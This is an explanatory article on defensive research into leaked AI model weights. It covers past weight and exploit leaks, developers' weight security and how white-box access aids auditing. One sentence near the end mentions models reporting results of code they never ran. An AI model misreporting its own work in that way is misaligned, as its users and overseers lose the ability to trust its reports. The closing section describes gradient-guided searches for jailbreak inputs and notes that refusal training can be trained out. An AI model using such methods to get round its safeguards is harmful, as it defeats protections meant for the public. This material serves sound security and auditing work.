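# Defensive security research on leaked or stolen AI model weights

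## What a weight leak is, and who has the model afterwards

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and they determine what the model computes from the text it receives. The companies that train the most capable models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the running model. A weight leak happens when a copy of the weights gets out without the developer's permission, through an accident, a broken agreement or theft.

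Security researchers have long taken apart attackers' malware and exploits (code that makes use of a specific software flaw) and built protections from what they find. Defensive research on leaked weights would do the same with AI models. A researcher with a copy could look for the model's weaknesses and for behaviour that someone hid in it, could learn to recognise the stolen model in use, and might also use the model for defensive work. Much of this remains untried on the models that matter most. Up to early December 2026 there was no public report of weights stolen from a leading closed model, so the evidence comes mostly from models whose developers published the weights, from controlled experiments and from the record of software leaks.

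### Why the file is enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through a long fixed series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the series again. The architecture is the plan of that series, including where each weight goes. The calculation doesn't need anything from the developer's servers.

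To run a stolen model, a thief needs its architecture and enough computing power as well as the weights, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how AI companies could protect their weights. The architecture is hard to keep secret, since many engineers must know it and one of them could memorise it and leave. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. Stealing the weights is attractive because it avoids the cost of training. According to figures RAND collected at the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief still has to find the hardware, which is difficult for the largest models.

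A leaked weight file doesn't include most of the developer's safety measures. It does include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests by changing its weights, though whoever holds the file can try to train it out again. The filters that scan requests and answers, the monitoring and the account checks are separate programs on the developer's side. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 generally and offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation, but the two have identical weights, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 runs behind more blocking filters, so a thief who copied the weights of one would have the other. The same summary describes an accident that is also the subject of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026,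 a software flag switched off the filters against help with biological weapons for contractors who rate the model's answers, without any change to the model itself.

Researchers distinguish customers from people who hold the weights file by the access each has. Customers have black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. Some services also show token probabilities or let customers train the model further on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. A black-box tester who wants to know why a model refused one request and answered another can only try more requests. A white-box tester can see where the two calculations diverge, or work out how a small change in the input would shift the answer.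 An attacker who has the file can do the same, and nobody can stop either of them by closing an account.

### Four situations

Whether a leak helps defenders depends on who ends up with white-box access, which varies a good deal among the cases people call leaks.

In a public leak, someone posts the model's weights where anyone can download them. Attackers then have the model, and so do outside defenders, meaning the security researchers, companies and agencies that protect others and had no part in training it. The developer is no longer the only one with the model, but it keeps everything else, including the original weights, earlier versions from training, the training data and records of how customers used the service. Outside defenders get only the leaked file, which may be a compressed version without documentation, and they must work out whether using it is legal.

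A copy may instead circulate in a small group, such as the members of a closed forum. The developer still has the original but may not know about the leak. Outside defenders have no copy until a member gives them one or investigators seize one, and even then a single agency might have the file while the rest of the field does not. This arrangement is also unstable, because each new holder could post the file publicly.

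People in national security worry most about secret theft, in which an intruder copies the weights and tells nobody. A state that steals a model has good reason to stay quiet, since publishing the weights would give them to its rivals and prompt the developer to investigate how the intruder got in. The thief and the developer both have white-box access, though the developer may not know that anyone else does. Outside defenders still have, at most, a customer's access to the official service.

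When a developer deliberately releases an open-weight model, the developer, attackers and defenders all hold the weights, as they do after a public leak. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls such models a public good where they lack dangerous capabilities, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them (Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*). He also considers them riskier than closed models because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Both points also apply to leaked models. Unlike a leak, a planned release lets the developer test the model first and decide to hold it back. The developer normally also publishes documentation and a licence, so defenders can work in the open and compare results.

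This complicates the case for defensive research on leaks. A secret theft gives the attacker the greatest advantage, but it leaves outside defenders with nothing to study. The developer doesn't need the leaked copy to study the model, because it has the original. It might still want to examine the copy for evidence about the leak, such as a change the thief made or a hidden mark that identifies which copy got out. Almost all the new knowledge about the model therefore goes to outside defenders, and they gain it only if the file reaches them.

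Even they may be able to get access to a model without a leak. Developers can let outsiders examine a model by agreement, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A leak adds less as developers provide more of this access.

### Leaks on record

The best-known leaks are all public ones, because a successful secret theft leaves no public record. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI story-writing and image generation. Its image model was soon circulating as a torrent, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA language models, someone posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan. Meta had been giving the models to approved researchers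 for non-commercial use. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. The copy was compressed and watermarked.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, "and arguably two", of a model that ranked among the best of its day, citing press reports on LLaMA and the Mistral model. The hedge seems right because the Mistral model was not the leader. A headline at the time described it as "nearing" the performance of GPT-4.

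These precedents are a poor guide to how a frontier model would leak now. Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders under conditions, and neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems. Today's leading companies do not give their best weights to customers, though they do run them in cloud providers' data centres. Models are also larger now. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas Anthropic described the weights it guards as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report.

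### Events of 2026 that were not weight leaks

Several incidents from 2026 come up in discussions of stolen models, although nobody is known to have taken weights in any of them. The one that sounds most like a theft involved Claude Mythos Preview. Aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that Anthropic withheld this model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model over the network. They could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

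They had black-box access to a model they had no right to use. Anthropic could end that access, but it could not have stopped them from using a copy of the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought biological misuse was unlikely and worried most that the contractors might have collected the model's answers to train another model.

In late March, aicentral reports, a misconfigured content-management system exposed internal documents about Mythos, and in a separate incident the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. The documents reveal what Anthropic thought of its model, and the source code reveals how the tool sends requests to a model and acts on the replies, but neither is enough to run Claude without Anthropic's servers.

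Copying a model's outputs is harder to separate from theft. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, defines a "distillation attack" as doing this systematically and without authorisation, while getting round controls such as regional restrictions. In February 2026, according to aicentral, the company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation attacks involving 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to actors linked to Alibaba.

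RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack on model weights. That makes sense for its purpose, since its study covers mimicry of a model as well as theft, and a rival who gains the model's capabilities has much of what a thief wants. For defensive research, the difference between distillation and theft matters, because a distilled model has its own weights from its own training and resembles the original only as far as it has learned to imitate it. A defender who found a flaw in the distilled model would have to show separately that the original has it too.

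### The developers' security in late 2026

According to ai.rud.is's summary of its August risk report, Anthropic expects stealing the weights themselves to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to use a strong model without safeguards in other ways. The RAND study rates how hard a system's weights are to steal on a five-level scale, based on which attackers the system can probably stop.

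| Level | What the system can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual hackers, and capable groups that are not trying hard |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
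| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few states with the greatest resources, at full effort |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Reuters could not verify the report, according to the version of its story in Daily Sabah. The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that defending against a state such as China requires much more.

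Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says there that it aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-states that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The company adds that no frontier developer is secure against these excluded attackers.

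The February edition is more exact about insiders. In it, Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic calls this tier of protection ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's level three. RAND expects a level-three system to stop insiders. Anthropic's programme does not cover the threat from the employees closest to the weights, so it seems to fall somewhat short of that level, which fits the reported rating.

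The large size of model weights helps defenders somewhat. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. At a hypothetical cap of 100 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights.

Such controls may only delay a determined state. In its summary of the study, RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced states have more than an 80 percent chance. These estimates assume a target with only ordinary commercial security and cover only one step of a theft. They therefore overstate the danger to a company at level three, and are more useful for comparing the two kinds of attacker.

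Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are working on security. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI told the press that model security is among its main priorities, ProtoThema reports. Rosen lists isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see among the missing measures, and concedes that such measures could slow development.

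Weak security doesn't prove theft, and ynet points out that the Financial Times had no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intruders of this kind usually go undiscovered for years. If a state already has a frontier model's weights, outside defenders probably have no copy of them and don't know they were stolen.

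## What earlier leaks of exploits and malware gave to defenders and attackers

Attackers' software has leaked often enough to leave a record of how both defenders and attackers used it. Some leaks contained exploits, while others contained malware, which attackers run once inside a system, or the tools used to build it. Defenders have gained most from leaked exploits, because an exploit leads them to a flaw that can be fixed.

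An exploit works because a program mishandles some unusual input. An analyst with a copy of the exploit can run it against the program in a laboratory, see which part fails, and report the flaw to the program's maker. The maker then writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and checks that it breaks nothing else. Every user then has to install it. Two quicker measures can protect users for part of that time. Defenders can write a detection signature, a pattern that security tools use to recognise the attack in files or network traffic, and the maker can tell customers which feature to switch off. Attackers who get the same copy have much less to do, since the exploit already works.

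### Vault 7: a leak without the code

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks published the first part of Vault 7, a collection of internal CIA documents about hacking tools, which a former CIA programmer had taken. WikiLeaks held back the tools themselves, so analysts at the network equipment maker Cisco had little more than test results and quality-assurance logs to work from (Ciccarone, 2017). From these they could tell that the CIA had malware for several families of Cisco routers and switches, and that the malware could copy data, redirect web traffic and run commands without leaving a log entry. Ciccarone wrote at first on the company's blog that Cisco could do little more until further details came out.

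Cisco's researchers kept comparing the documents with the company's products, and by 17 March they had found a flaw. Cisco switches can work together as a cluster, whose members send each other instructions over Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. A switch should accept these instructions only from other members, but the affected switches accepted them from anyone who could open a Telnet connection. They also mishandled malformed instructions, so an attacker could send one and take full control of the switch without a password.

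The flaw, CVE-2017-3881, affected 318 products and was not among the problems WikiLeaks had highlighted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cisco Finds Critical Vulnerability In WikiLeaks Docs*. Cisco knew of no malicious use at that point. It published detection signatures the same day and advised customers to switch off Telnet. The advisory, reproduced in AusCERT's *Cisco IOS and IOS XE Software Cluster Management Protocol Remote Code Execution* (2017), lists no workarounds, even though it explains that switching off Telnet closes the attacker's way in. Cisco seems not to have counted that step as a workaround.

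The patch took longer. An outside researcher published working exploit code on 10 April, but Cisco did not add the fixed software to its advisory until 8 May. For those four weeks, anyone could download an exploit for a flaw that had no patch. CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Cisco CMP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2017), from the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, recommended watching network traffic with Cisco's signatures. It also suggested that owners consider giving up clustering, even after patching.

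According to AusCERT, Cisco acknowledged in April 2019 that attackers had exploited the flaw, and it pointed to a campaign that hijacked the internet's address records. Those attackers might have learned of the flaw from the CIA documents, the researcher's code or Cisco's advisory. All of these trace back to the leak, so the leak probably did some harm. Still, Vault 7 helped defenders about as much as a leak can. Cisco learned of a serious flaw that an intelligence agency apparently already knew about, and most of its customers had a way to protect themselves before any exploit was public.

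### Hacking Team: the exploits came out before the patches

The Italian company Hacking Team sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including emails, source code and working exploits for flaws that nobody had fixed. One exploit targeted Flash Player, the Adobe plug-in that many browsers then used for video and games. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, but by then criminals had added the exploit to several exploit kits, which are packages that automatically attack anyone who visits a malicious web page. The security company FireEye found two Chinese espionage groups using it within days of the leak.

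Researchers kept reading and found two more Flash flaws, which Adobe fixed on 14 July. They also found a flaw in Windows' font handling, for which Microsoft issued an emergency patch on 20 July. The leak thus let both companies quickly fix flaws that a spyware seller had been keeping to itself. But it also exposed ordinary users to exploits that Hacking Team's customers had previously aimed at chosen targets, who may have included journalists and dissidents. Anyone with Flash who opened a malicious web page was now at risk.

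The emails were also useful, though researchers who work from stolen correspondence face legal and ethical questions. Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky learned from press coverage of the emails that an exploit writer had once offered Hacking Team an attack on Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash. They didn't have that exploit, so they wrote a detection signature from an older one the same man had published, guessing that he would reuse his coding habits. In November 2015 the signature caught an unknown Silverlight exploit, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2016.

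Attackers also kept finding uses for the files. In 2020 Kaspersky reported that spies had infected diplomats' computers with a modified version of a Hacking Team implant. The implant sits in the firmware that starts a computer, so it can survive a reinstallation of Windows, and patching Flash does not protect against it.

### The Shadow Brokers: the patch came first

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and tried to auction them. Its first public batch, in August 2016, included an exploit for a flaw in Cisco firewalls that Cisco didn't know about, and the company began to ship fixes within about two weeks. The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, came out later. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and let an attacker run code on another machine without its user doing anything. The NSA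 had kept the flaw secret for more than five years.

When the NSA learned that EternalBlue might have been stolen, it warned Microsoft. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, MS17-010, for all the Windows versions it still supported. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, so users had a month to install the patch before the exploit was public. Many didn't, and within two weeks internet scans were finding tens of thousands of machines with DoublePulsar, an NSA implant from the same release.

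WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), began spreading on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It reached about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's NHS trusts. Microsoft released patches for Windows XP and other unsupported versions on 13 May, but these systems accounted for few of the infections. According to Kaspersky, about 98 percent were on Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months.

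A captured sample of the WannaCry worm did more to stop the first wave than the leaked exploit did. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing anything else. He registered it, and the worm then shut itself down on any machine that could reach the address.

On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, NotPetya used EternalBlue again. It began with a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread into multinational companies. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger a network of patched ones.

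When the EternalBlue exploit was published, Microsoft had already learned of the flaw from the NSA's private warning, although the case is often described as a leak that led to a patch. The publication gave a working exploit to people who could not have built one. Secrecy had not kept the NSA's tools from attackers either. A Chinese espionage group known as Buckeye had used some of them since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Windows tools became public.

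### The iPhone exploit kits of 2026

iPhone exploits are expensive, and until recently they were seen mostly in operations against selected people. Two kits, Coruna and DarkSword, show how such tools spread. The existence of both became public in March 2026, but only DarkSword itself leaked publicly.

The Coruna kit contains 23 exploits that combine into five complete ways to take over an iPhone, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Google's analysts first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer they saw it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was attacking selected visitors, and they collected more pieces before the group's server went offline. At the end of the year, Chinese criminals put the kit on a large number of fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency,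 and attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone. Google did not obtain the complete kit until then. One of the criminals' sites served a debugging version, which revealed the internal names its developers used.

The Coruna kit probably began as a Western government tool. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. Bruce Schneier thinks it reached Russia through a Trenchant employee. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reported in October 2025 that a former general manager at L3Harris had admitted selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker. Coruna's name was not yet public, so the link between that sale and the kit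 is an inference.

If the inference is right, Coruna is the closest software parallel to a secret theft of weights. Several groups of attackers had the kit while outside defenders held only fragments, and defenders got the rest because criminals used it carelessly and on a large scale. By then the kit was much less useful to defenders. When Google captured the exploit for the first flaw it identified, Apple had fixed that flaw more than a year earlier, and the kit didn't work on current versions of iOS. The analysts still learned attack techniques that nobody had published. Owners of old devices also benefited, because Apple issued updates for iOS 15 and 16, which it had largely stopped maintaining.

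DarkSword chains six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes its use since November 2025 by a Turkish surveillance company, by the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, and by a third group that targeted people in Saudi Arabia. Attackers began using three of the flaws before Apple knew of them. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple had patched all six by the release of iOS 26.3, before Google published its findings on 18 March 2026.

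Days later, by 24 March, someone had posted a newer version of the kit on the code-sharing site GitHub (Jungco, 2026, *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*). A researcher at the email security company Proofpoint told The Hacker News (2026) that the files had come directly from a website the suspected Russian group was using for its attacks. On 26 March Proofpoint saw a different Russian state group, TA446, send emails that led to DarkSword. Proofpoint had never seen this group target Apple devices before. Proofpoint's products blocked the messages sent to its own customers, but the company did not know whether any of the attacks had succeeded.

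Apple had already released fixes, but many people could get them only by moving to iOS 26, which some avoided because they disliked its new look or its AI features. On 24 March Apple released iOS 18.7.7, which brought the fixes to iOS 18, but offered it only for a few older models. It extended the update to many more on 1 April, so that phones with automatic updates would install it. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) gives DarkSword as the reason and notes that the fixes first shipped in 2025. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, estimated that about 20 percent of users were still on older versions (The Hacker News, 2026).

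The leak may well have made Apple act sooner, although Google's report and the attacks themselves also put pressure on it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaws DarkSword exploits to the list that federal agencies must patch, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. Security specialists disagreed about how alarming the leak was. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought attackers were very likely exploiting vulnerable phones at scale. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells management and security software for Apple devices, took the episode as evidence that Apple's defences work, because updated phones were safe.

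The source code gave researchers a rare view of the spyware industry. *Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026) reports that the kit supported 28 device models and 156 firmware versions, each with its own memory layout. Its makers would need hundreds of test phones to keep up with Apple. The code also searched for cryptocurrency apps, which a tool meant only for police work would have little reason to do. In Jamf's tests the exploit succeeded less than half the time, so the leaked kit was worse than the professional product some coverage suggested. These findings did not expose a new flaw for Apple to fix.

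The clearest practical gain for defenders was in detection. In April 2026 Censys, a company that scans the internet, compared the exploit files it could fetch from a sample of 100 web properties. *What Is DarkSword?* (Censys, 2026) reports that six of the 18 file types existed in only one version, because their users had copied the leaked files unchanged. A defender can recognise such a file by its hash, a short string computed from its contents. The operators also change servers quickly, but the hash of the login page they use to control attacks stayed the same. Of seven servers showing that page, five had not been showing it a week earlier.

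Google had named three users of the DarkSword kit before the leak, and Censys counted at least seven unrelated operators. On 30 July, Censys could see 27 servers and 180 web properties connected with the kit. These figures don't measure the number of victims, and Censys considers them too low. They suggest that the kit was still attracting users four months after the patches reached most iPhones.

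### Leaked malware: signatures for defenders, a starter kit for criminals

Leaked malware may not give defenders anything to patch, but its code can reveal how the program hides and communicates with its operators, which helps defenders recognise and block it. Sometimes the code also leads to a tool for undoing the damage. Criminals get a working program that they can rename and use.

Mirai infected internet-connected cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. After it had knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's site offline, its author posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, under the name Anna-senpai. The author may have published it to avoid blame, since having the code would no longer identify who wrote it. On 21 October somebody else used a Mirai network to attack Dyn, a company that translated web addresses for many large sites,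 and Twitter, Netflix and others became hard to reach. In late November an altered version disabled the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

The published source code of the Mirai botnet showed how an infected device reports to its operator, which made it easier for researchers to trace the infections later. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, and about 600,000 infected devices at the botnet's peak. The code also contained the list of about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords that Mirai used to get into devices, so defenders could check whether their own devices accepted them.

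Restarting a camera removed the Mirai malware from its memory, but another infected device could find the camera and break in again within minutes. To prevent this, owners had to change the password, but many didn't know their camera had one, and on some models they couldn't change it. The Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai recalled some of its products in the United States, but the recall didn't cover the many other brands and countries affected.

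The leak of the Babuk ransomware helped defenders more, because it let them recover some victims' files. Ransomware of this kind encrypts files using a public key, and only the matching private key can unlock them. A copy of the program therefore can't help recover the files unless the programmers made a mistake or the private key comes with it. When a member of the Babuk gang posted its source code in September 2021, he included private keys for some past victims. By late October, the antivirus company Avast had used this material to build a free decryptor.

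After the Babuk ransomware leaked, a decryptor helped only the victims whose keys were in the leak. The leaked code gave other criminals a tested way to encrypt VMware ESXi servers, each of which can run dozens of a company's systems. In May 2023 the security company SentinelOne reported ten ransomware families with ESXi versions derived from Babuk. The leak contributed little to a later decryptor for one offshoot, called Tortilla. Cisco's researchers obtained the decryptor through the investigation that led to the operator's arrest in Amsterdam, and it could help all of his victims because he had used the same key for each.

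The LockBit group supplied its ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. Its builder, the program that makes a customised copy of the ransomware for each attack, leaked in September 2022, apparently after a quarrel with a developer. A criminal can use the builder by filling in a configuration file, without understanding the code. A gang called Bl00dy was using it within about a week of the leak. In August 2023 Kaspersky reported that it had identified 396 different LockBit samples, 312 of them made with the leaked builder.

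The leak of LockBit's builder did not give victims a decryptor, because the builder generates a new key pair for each user, who keeps the private key. After an international police operation seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, the FBI said it had more than 7,000 decryption keys to offer victims.

The LockBit leak also made it harder to identify attackers. It made the builder's output easier to recognise, but a match no longer meant that the LockBit group was involved. In 77 of Kaspersky's samples, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit. DarkSword raised the same difficulty because TA446 used the same version of the kit as another Russian group. Investigators linked TA446 to the attack partly through a web domain they already associated with it.

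### FireEye: the victim publishes the countermeasures

FireEye had a better starting point than any of these defenders, because it owned what the attackers took. Its red teams broke into clients' networks, with permission, to show them their weaknesses. On 8 December 2020 the company announced that a state-sponsored intruder had stolen some of the red teams' tools. The US government later attributed the wider campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them, and it had seen no evidence of either, so it prepared for both.

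With the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures on GitHub for anyone to use. They were detection rules for several common kinds of security software. Some searched files for code unique to the tools, and others looked for distinctive network traffic or for the traces that a tool leaves on a computer while it runs. Because FireEye had the original code, it could write the rules and test them against it without waiting for an attack or obtaining the thief's copy. Other companies, including competitors, could add the rules to their own products the same day.

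FireEye also said that the stolen collection ranged from simple scripts for exploring a network to complete systems for controlling hacked computers. Some of the tools were already public, or were modified versions of public ones. None used a zero-day, so FireEye had no secret flaws to report to other companies. It published a list of 16 known flaws that the tools could exploit and that organisations should fix first. All of them already had patches, so the list mainly helped overworked administrators decide which to apply first. The security company Qualys counted about 7.5 million unfixed instances of these flaws on its customers' systems, nearly all of them from eight flaws in Microsoft products.

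FireEye's detection rules recognise the tools as FireEye wrote them, so a skilled thief can avoid detection by rewriting the parts the rules match. Anyone can see which parts those are by reading the published rules. Publishing them also spoiled the tools for FireEye's own red teams, since any client with up-to-date security software would now detect them. FireEye accepted this because the rules would at least stop less skilled criminals if the tools became public.

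The harm the countermeasures prevented is hard to estimate. No known outbreak followed the theft, but perhaps the thief never intended to use the tools, which were less valuable than the access it already had. People learned far more from FireEye's investigation of how the intruder had got in. On 13 December the company reported that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed these updates, including several US government departments. The discovery came from the company's willingness to investigate and disclose its own breach, and had little to do with the stolen tools.

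FireEye was in much the same position as an AI developer whose model weights have been stolen. It still had the original, and other defenders depended on what it decided to share.

### Would defenders have been better off without the leaks?

It is easy to credit a leak with every patch that followed it. The dates are a first check on that.

| What leaked | When a patch was available | Known attacks with the leaked material |
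|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's exploits, 5 July 2015 | 3 days later for the first Flash flaw, 15 days later for the Windows font flaw | Within 3 days |
| CIA documents in Vault 7, 7 March 2017 | 62 days later for the Cisco flaw | Cisco acknowledged exploitation of the flaw in April 2019; its origin is unclear |
| The NSA's EternalBlue, 14 April 2017 | 31 days earlier | WannaCry, 28 days later |
| DarkSword, by 24 March 2026 | Weeks to months earlier on iOS 26; about a week later for many phones on iOS 18 | Within days |

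The makers of the software that EternalBlue and DarkSword exploited already knew about the flaws before the exploits were published, so they did not learn of them from the leaks. The Vault 7 and Hacking Team leaks are better evidence that leaks help defenders. Cisco, Adobe and Microsoft learned from the stolen files about flaws that the people who already knew of them were unlikely to report.

What would have happened otherwise is a matter of estimate, because nobody can observe the same flaw without the leak. Someone else might have found it anyway. In a 2017 study of about 200 zero-day exploits, RAND estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who used public records of flaws in browsers and phones, put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. If the chance stays the same every year, then over the five years that the NSA kept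 EternalBlue's flaw to itself, somebody else would find it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 25 percent

on RAND's figure, and 56 to 67 percent on the others. The range is wide, and flaws differ a great deal in how hard they are to find. Even so, it makes it difficult to assume either that a secret flaw will stay secret or that defenders would soon have found it without help. The person who finds it might also be another attacker.

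The selection of cases also skews the evidence. Leaks become well known when they lead to a famous outbreak or a striking discovery. Other leaks get little attention, and secret thefts are mostly missing from the record. Much of the analysis comes from security companies, which know the subject well but also sell protection against what they describe. A handful of cases selected this way can't show how often leaks do more good than harm.

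The cases support the narrower conclusion that makers benefit from learning about a flaw, but that a public leak is a harmful way to inform them. The NSA's private warning gave Microsoft a month to prepare, and Google gave Apple several months. The Hacking Team leak gave Adobe no warning. But a private report isn't always available. The CIA and Hacking Team wanted to keep using their methods, so the realistic alternative to those leaks was continued secrecy. A leak therefore does the most good when attackers already have the exploit and defenders don't, as with Coruna for most of 2025, and the most harm when it gives the exploit to many people who had no such tool before.

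### When defenders gained

In the cases where leaked material clearly helped defenders, it led them to a specific flaw, and someone responsible for the product could fix it and get the fix to the people at risk. Cisco fixed such a flaw after the Vault 7 leak, although its customers waited two months for the patch. Adobe fixed one within days of the Hacking Team leak.

LockBit's leaked builder did not reveal a flaw in anyone's product, so defenders could do little beyond writing signatures for its output. Babuk was a partial exception because, although Avast had no flaw to patch, it had the private keys, which were just as specific, and could offer victims a decryptor to download. Mirai did expose a specific weakness, the factory passwords, but the manufacturers were scattered and many had no way to update cameras they had already sold.

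A patch also has to come in a form that people will install. Microsoft had fixed EternalBlue's flaw two months before WannaCry, but the worm still spread to many machines whose owners had not installed the update. Unlike stolen weights, exploits lose much of their value as patches spread, but only on the machines that get the patch. Apple had already patched the flaws DarkSword exploited when the kit leaked, but on 1 April it had to release the same fixes again in an update that people who didn't want iOS 26 were willing to install.

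## Finding a model's weaknesses from its weights

In a language model, the closest equivalent of a software flaw is an input that makes the model do something its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file so that a model working for someone else will read and follow it. Models can also fail without an attacker, for example by reporting the results of code they never ran. Researchers already look for all of these problems through developers' services. With a leaked copy they could also look inside the model, and experiments on other models suggest that this helps, though less reliably than one might expect.

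### What the weights let a researcher do

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. Prompting can reveal failures, but no finite number of prompts can show that a model will never fail. Testers also have to guess which prompts to try, and may miss the ones that matter. With access to the weights, auditors can also use gradients to guide their search, inspect the model's activations, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples.

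A researcher who has a model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. She first chooses a failure to look for, such as complying with a request the model should refuse, and a score for how close the model comes to it, such as the probability it gives to a compliant answer. Through a service she could only change the input and see whether the result looks better, but the weights let her calculate the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. She tests the most promising changes, keeps those that raise the score, and repeats. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so she can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to test. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think that people, or searches without gradients,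 would be very unlikely to find them.

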